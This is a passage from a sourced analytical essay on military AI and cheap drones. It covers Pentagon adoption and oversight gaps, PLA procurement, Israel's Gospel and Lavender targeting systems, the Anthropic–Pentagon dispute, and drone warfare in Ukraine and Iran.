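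Senior officials admit that the military's use of AI in other areas has not kept up with its use in targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that the military was very good at tactical uses of AI but could not yet connect its supply and procurement data well enough to prepare for a war of 90 to 180 days, Harper reported. His colleague James Mazol said computing power was one of the biggest shortages. The Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centers, so it has asked Congress to fund secure data centers of its own.

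### How much the Pentagon's fast uptake proves

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its main AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into its research and engineering department. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, warned that the move would slow adoption by treating AI as a research project. But Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped the office move much more quickly. Neither side is neutral, since Radha Plumb used to run the office and Mapes now helps to run it.

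Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued a strategy in January 2026 that called for an "AI-first" force. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not required by law, and the department must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Office work has sped up too. A Pentagon official quoted in Fortune (2026) said AI could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200 hours.

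Maven's users doubled in nine months, which counts against any version of the adoption-capacity view in which large, established forces are always slow. Horowitz could reply that learning a new program requires little reorganization. But he and Plumb also describe a harder case, the Pentagon's effort to link its command centers across all the services, which reached a basic working version in 18 months and was in use worldwide six months later. They attribute this speed to changing procedures along with the technology. If they are right, a large bureaucracy can reorganize fast when its leaders insist on it, so adoption capacity is less fixed than the example of Britain's battleship admirals suggests.

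It is less clear how deep the recent changes go. The strategy set a July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has not announced the projects' status. They argue that AI will stay in a few early-adopting offices without more staff, testing and infrastructure.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI safeguards in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February. The division meant to make these systems safe and trustworthy had filled three of its ten positions, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. By April the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. The council that coordinates this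 work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four reported no requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI. EconoTimes notes that the sample is too small to represent the whole department. GAO conducted the survey in mid-2025, before the new strategy.

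These findings concern oversight. Weak oversight can speed up adoption in the short run, but it hurts the military later if soldiers stop using systems they do not trust. GAO reports that the Pentagon justified its responsible AI program partly as a way to overcome hesitancy. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent, according to Steckler. The captain who put off the AI update in 2024 is a small example of what can happen when a crew has no good evidence that a system works.

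### China: fast experiments in an untested force

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan for what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which operations are built around AI. They see this as the last of three stages in an army's development, after mechanization, which adds modern vehicles and weapons, and "informatization," which adds networks and data. The PLA wants to use AI to find weak points in an enemy's sensors, communications and command posts and strike them quickly.

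The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat data for training AI and few officers who have commanded in battle. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In a 2024 review of Chinese military journals, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that Chinese experts also worried about collecting and managing military data.

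The best public evidence of what the PLA is trying to buy comes from a later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The researchers collected procurement documents that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and used keywords and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 related to AI. A language model translated the documents, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others concerned finding ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan.

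Many of the PLA's requests gave companies only three to six months to deliver and usually offered small sums. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a way to try many ideas and quickly find out which work. China's state-owned arms companies have struggled with the technologies that intelligentized warfare needs, so the PLA is also looking for commercial suppliers. However, many requests exclude companies less than three years old. Not all do, since some were for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023.

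The PLA also asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. This supports the view that access matters, because the PLA evidently considers American hardware worth seeking despite export controls. But the study does not report how many such requests the PLA made or whether it got the chips.

The 9,000 requests include data collection and equipment that could support AI, such as security cameras for military bases, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers saw no classified documents and had no information on how well any product performed or whether the PLA adopted it. Similarly, a Chinese analyst who had read only the 2023 announcement of Replicator would have wrongly expected the United States to have thousands of new drones by 2025.

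The PLA may be good at something the Pentagon finds hard, which is buying small amounts of new technology quickly and dropping what fails. Or it may be collecting prototypes that its officers do not know how to use. The procurement study supports the first interpretation more directly, but only for the early stage of adoption. Replicator failed at the later stage of equipping and training thousands of units, which is much harder than buying a prototype on a six-month contract.

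The PLA may hope that AI will compensate for its organizational weakness. Probasco and colleagues suggest that it wants decision-support systems partly because it does not trust its officers' judgment. If this worked, access to AI would reduce the need for good officers. These systems could help headquarters staff who have time and reliable networks. They would be riskier for a junior commander whose communications the enemy is jamming, because an officer who cannot judge a situation will also have trouble noticing when the software is wrong.

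### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Israel had the combat experience and data that the PLA lacks. In the war after Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military used two main decision-support systems. The Gospel suggests buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Israel's military has publicly confirmed that it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said before the war that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that AI had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. These figures come from a named official, although he had an interest in making the system look good.

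Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about it in April 2024 for *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the military knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that commanders at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

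The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ most on how carefully people checked the results, and outsiders cannot resolve that disagreement without the military's records.

Abraham's sources described a system that depended on years of surveillance. It used information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and looked for traits it had learned from known militants, such as changing phones often or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. A rival that copied the software but had no such data could do little with it. Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had also prepared for using AI in targeting. Its commander published a book in 2021 that proposed using AI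 to remove the human bottleneck in finding targets.

Israeli intelligence had the data and an organization that could generate targets at great speed, but neither prevented the attack of October 7. The *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack more than a year earlier, but that officials wrongly considered it beyond the group's abilities.

Israel also depended on American companies for computing. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the October 7 attack. The data the military stored with Microsoft doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021. The usage figures suggest that the military needed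 more computing capacity during the war than it had of its own, but they do not show how much of it was used to choose targets.

### What happens when a supplier refuses

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The next month Microsoft said its own review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry but continued other work for the government, including cybersecurity. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data by then, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft's decision therefore did not end Israel's access to cloud computing.

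The United States had a similar dispute with one of its own companies. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026. The military used Claude through Maven in the attack on Iran two days later. On March 3 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

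The Pentagon soon found alternatives. On May 1 it increased the number of companies that could provide advanced AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry). In June officials said that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, had supported targeting in Iran (Sunil 2026, *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*). No public evidence establishes how well Grok performed compared with Claude. Even so, one company's refusal limits the Pentagon less when several others offer similar models.

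The courts have not settled the dispute. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic by blacklisting it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On November 20 Morse considered a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

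The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other American companies build comparable models. An ally that rents its AI from American companies can also switch providers, as Israel apparently did, but switching would not help if the American government cut off access. The ally would then need enough chips of its own to run open-weight models, along with engineers who could adapt the models to the work its forces already do.

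## Do cheap drones and copied software give weaker forces military power?

A force that cannot afford a program like Maven can still buy hobby-drone motors and cameras, download image-recognition software and copy a weapon that another country has tested in battle. Hitting one vehicle or building from far away once took expensive missiles and the industry of a great power. People who expect AI and drones to narrow the gap between weak and strong forces think small states and armed groups can now buy much of that accuracy.

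Horowitz accepts much of this view, although his own theory stresses organization. He calls large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass". Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) write in *Stealth and Scale* that weak powers can get precise weapons far more easily than in the past and can afford to use them in bulk. Horowitz said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that the fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea, Israel and Iran had proved that "a change in the character of warfare has occurred".

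Horowitz was more doubtful in 2016, when he, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defenses could shoot them down. Almost a dozen states then had armed drones, typically large aircraft like the Reaper, and a defender could easily justify firing a missile at one. Using missiles is harder to justify against hundreds of drones that each cost far less than the missile.

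Precise mass fits Horowitz's earlier theory if it is only a claim about who can get accurate weapons, since the theory already predicted that cheap innovations would spread quickly when they require little reorganization. The theory gives less support to the idea that weak forces gain on strong ones, because strong forces can buy cheap weapons too. If using drones well requires a lot of reorganization, the theory predicts that young or flexible forces will benefit more than forces that are merely poor.

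### What AI adds to a cheap drone in Ukraine

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. An FPV drone sends live video to a pilot, who usually crashes it into the target. Drones caused roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties by October 2025, according to the US Army War College's journal War Room (2025).

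AI had little to do with most of this. In 2024 Ukraine's industry built nearly two million drones, and Ukraine started buying 10,000 with AI features, about one for every 200 built. Cheap drones with human pilots had therefore changed the fighting at the front before AI guidance was common. The production and purchase figures come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for which Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers.

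The most useful AI feature so far is terminal guidance, which flies the drone over the last stretch to its target. A pilot steers the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. The link often fails near the target because Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 meters. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lock on from outside that radius.

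Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border, where satellite navigation is unreliable. Some carry a computer that works out the drone's position by comparing its camera images with stored satellite images and terrain data. But operators of the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, still steered most of the final approach by hand when Bondar wrote.

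Terminal guidance has since improved. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) described a Ukrainian drone that can lock on from 1,000 meters away and hit a vehicle moving at 80 kilometers an hour. But a human still has to find the target and commit to the strike.

Bondar estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs $50 to $100. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that the module adds 10 to 20 percent to the cost of a drone, and cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent.

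No published controlled trial supports these numbers, and some of the people Bondar interviewed sell the equipment. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time, so they have less to gain. A drone counted as successful may also hit a tank without destroying it. Still, because the module is so cheap, the estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion. Even if the module only doubled the hit rate and added 20 percent to the drone's price, each hit would cost 40 percent less.

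Guidance software also replaces some human skill. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. This is good evidence for the access view, because a force with the software has less training to organize.

### What Ukraine had to build around its drones

Much of the software was free to copy. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the front. The footage and quick feedback from soldiers about what failed were harder to get than the software.

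The American company Skydio came from the world's leading AI economy and had better technology than most Ukrainian workshops, but in 2022 it knew less about the war. It had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it. Over the next two years, Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine and used what they learned to build a drone that could resist jamming and fly without GPS.

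Ukraine also changed its institutions. It created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, whose commander complained that Ukrainian jamming often disrupted Ukrainian drones. Fixing that takes coordination between units, which a military can't buy from a drone maker. The military approved guidance modules as separate products so that units could fit them to many kinds of drone, though fitting one company's targeting kit to a new type could take up to a month. Units can order approved models with points on a state marketplace, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

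Soldiers were skeptical of The Fourth Law's modules at first, but a frontline unit ordered the first batch and all of the first ten launches hit their targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a report in *Le Monde*. A war for survival gives people a strong reason to try such technology, but a peacetime army needs a different reason.

Long-range strikes need even more organization. One Lyutyi drone operator told Bondar that he usually received a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with satellite images, radar data and minute-by-minute instructions. A route can have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defenses, and allies supply some of the intelligence used to plan it. An armed group that copied the drone would lack most of this intelligence and planning.

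Access to parts also matters. China has banned sales of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine, which still relies on Chinese-made DJI drones for some jobs. Bondar found that the ban was one of the pressures that shaped Ukraine's own drone industry.

Russia adapted too, as Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defense institute RUSI, describes in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (2025). Russian troops covered vehicles and positions with nets, added jammers and taught infantry to shoot at drones. From the summer of 2024, a new center called Rubicon developed drone units and tactics. Russian forces also got better at finding Ukrainian drone pilots and attacking them with artillery, bombs and drones.

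Russia and Ukraine have both developed drones that can lock on to a target, but the Institute for the Study of War found that these still relied on people to tell targets apart. Ukraine encrypts its guidance software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. Encryption may protect a lead for a while, but by mid-2025 Ukraine was still slowly losing ground. Drones had helped its smaller army prevent a large breakthrough, a considerable gain in power, but had not enabled it to regain the initiative.

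### Iran's missiles and drones in 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in four days, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The launch rate then fell steeply, probably because air strikes had destroyed launchers and disrupted command, and because Iran was saving what remained.

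In the first month of the war, Iran attacked the Gulf states with at least 1,372 missiles and 4,415 drones, according to an NBC News count cited in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026). Iran also fired about 650 medium-range missiles at Israel. Defenders intercepted almost 90 percent of those, and 24 civilians died. Jalal (2026), in *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*, interprets Iran's focus on the Gulf as a way to put indirect pressure on Washington.

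Iran's best-known drone, the Shahed, flies into its target and costs about $35,000. Military Times (2026) compares this with about $4 million for a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor, 114 times as much. But according to CSIS, defenders generally did not fire Patriots at drones. The Gulf states mostly used helicopters, airplanes and short-range weapons. Breaking Defense reports some exceptions, and notes that a Patriot can be worth firing if the Shahed would otherwise destroy something more valuable.

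Ballistic missiles used up more of the expensive interceptors than drones did. The United States used more than half of its prewar stock of THAAD interceptors and 30 to 60 percent of its SM-3s, mainly defending Israel. It also used roughly half of its PAC-3s. By July the Pentagon was warning that Patriot and THAAD interceptors were running low, according to *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026). Only a country with a rocket industry, or with a sponsor that has one, can deplete an enemy's interceptors this way. Breaking Defense and CSIS also attribute Iran's results to the number, range and accuracy of its weapons, without giving AI a role.

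On March 4, cheap weapons helped Iran close the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 percent of the world's oil and gas trade. American warships stopped nearly every missile, drone and small boat that attacked them, James Jackson writes in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026), but the strait was still closed three months later. The owner of an unarmed oil tanker will not accept the small risk of a hit that a navy can. Iran's location multiplied the effect of its weapons, and few other weak states have a comparable waterway to threaten.

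Organization mattered too. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) traces Iran's resilience to its "mosaic defense", a decentralized command system that Iran formalized in 2005 so its forces could keep fighting after an enemy killed their leaders. Iran had therefore spent two decades preparing to use cheap weapons in this way.

Shuker and Milburn's July judgment that Iran was dictating the terms of peace now looks premature. The United States resumed its naval blockade that month, and by November 18 talks had stalled, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026). Iran had damaged at least eleven American bases and made the war harder for its enemies, but it had been unable to protect its leaders, its navy or much of its airspace.

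### The United States copies the Shahed

The American version of the Shahed is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. According to Air Data News, it is based on a target drone that imitated the Shahed so that troops could practice shooting Shaheds down. LUCAS can carry about 40 pounds for around 500 miles.

In 2025 Hegseth ordered the military to buy cheap drones faster. Four months later, in December, the command responsible for the Middle East announced a unit to operate them (The Jerusalem Post). The unit first used LUCAS drones in combat on the first day of the war with Iran (Defense One, *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran*, 2026). By mid-March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce them (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026).

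The U.S. military struggled with Replicator, but it fielded a new drone in well under a year. It started with an existing design and one command that wanted it, and at first it had to equip only one squadron. Supplying the whole force will be harder, but deliveries have grown. The Pentagon sent more than 25,000 systems to U.S. Central Command's region in 2026, including equipment for shooting drones down, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

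Iran had also developed its attack drones partly by reverse engineering Israeli ones, whose design went back to a West German model from the Cold War, and Russia builds the Shahed under license, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026). Copying helped Iran get the weapon, and later helped the United States, its strongest enemy, build LUCAS. The United States could use LUCAS alongside bombers, satellites and aircraft carriers, which Iran had no cheap way to copy.

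### Armed groups: imposing costs or taking territory

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have fired Shahed drones at targets in the Red Sea and used drone boats to disrupt shipping since the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023. The US Navy shot at the drones with interceptors that cost far more. But Iran gave the Houthis much of this arsenal, and their drone boats are relatively simple. Although the campaign is good evidence that a state can make an armed group more dangerous by sharing weapons, it is poor evidence that AI makes such groups more dangerous.

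By December 2026 the Houthis were also advancing along Yemen's western coast toward the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, against Saudi-backed forces. Drones may have helped, but the Houthis needed troops to occupy the coast. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* summarizes the military writer Amos Fox's broader argument that drones in long land wars cannot take territory, hold it or protect the people who live there.

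During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, fighters from the Islamic State, which had no state sponsor, dropped grenades from modified commercial drones that they flew by remote control. The drones killed and wounded soldiers and slowed the attack on the city, but the group still lost it. The group lacked the air defenses, heavy weapons and allies it needed to hold its territory.

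AI guidance could make such attacks more effective, since it is cheap and takes little training to use. An armed group could probably copy a guidance module sooner than it could build an intelligence service to find targets for long-range drones. The danger to parked aircraft and oil tankers may therefore grow much faster than the group's ability to defeat an army.

### Do drones reward the forces that were already strong?

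Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones tend to help the stronger side. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which modern defenses endanger any aircraft that exposes itself. To survive against these defenses, drones need jamming, decoys, good intelligence and skilled crews, which strong forces are more likely to have.

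Azerbaijan had several advantages besides drones in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, although many commentators credited drones with its victory. It spent more than three times as much on defense as Armenia that year. Turkey supplied it with electronic warfare units as well as drones, and by some accounts Turkish commanders ran the drone campaign. Armenia also moved troops in the open by day and put its air defenses too far forward.

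The most important battle was for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and over cliffs to reach it. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian vehicles, so the soldiers fought in the streets with portable anti-tank missiles and artillery support. Armenia surrendered after the city fell.

The study covers only large drones, which weigh more than 600 kilograms. An army that loses a few of those loses a large part of its fleet, while Ukraine can lose thousands of FPV drones and keep attacking. But Calcara and colleagues also concluded that drones alone could not make up for being the weaker side in a conventional war, and Ukraine's experience so far supports that conclusion.

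In RUSI's *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (2026), Bronk also argues against relying on drones for long-range attacks. He writes that Russia and Ukraine each launch waves of 250 to 500 one-way drones a night, and that defenders shoot down the vast majority. A wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million, about as much as a salvo of advanced cruise missiles. It also takes thousands of people to transport, program, launch and protect the drones.

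A strong air force also has cheap precision weapons. Bronk puts the price of a basic guided bomb at $20,000 to $30,000, slightly less than a Shahed, and one jet can drop several on each flight, but the jet first has to get past the enemy's air defenses. In the war with Iran, American aircraft switched to cheap short-range bombs once they controlled much of the sky.

Drones can be worth launching even if most never reach their targets. Plichta's *Precise mass in action* (2025) found that Ukraine's one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025 did Russia severe harm despite its air defenses. Bronk himself told a reporter in May 2026 that deep strikes had forced Russia to move air defenses away from the front, which opened the way for more medium-range attacks, according to The Independent's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for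 the Russian army* (2026).

Defenders can also run out of interceptors. Politico's *5 ways the Iran war shows NATO is not ready* (2026) reports that Russia was making 6,000 to 7,000 one-way drones a month by April 2026, and that Bronk expected NATO countries to use up their best interceptors within weeks of a war starting. Cheaper defenses would help, but a country has to buy them and train crews before an attack.

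Bronk's advice is for NATO air forces that can choose between drones and better weapons for the jets they already own. Ukraine turned to FPV drones largely because it was short of soldiers, shells and conventional weapons, and its commanders still valued artillery and anti-tank missiles when they could get them. A force without those alternatives can gain a lot from drones, even if a richer force would gain more by spending the same money on bombs.
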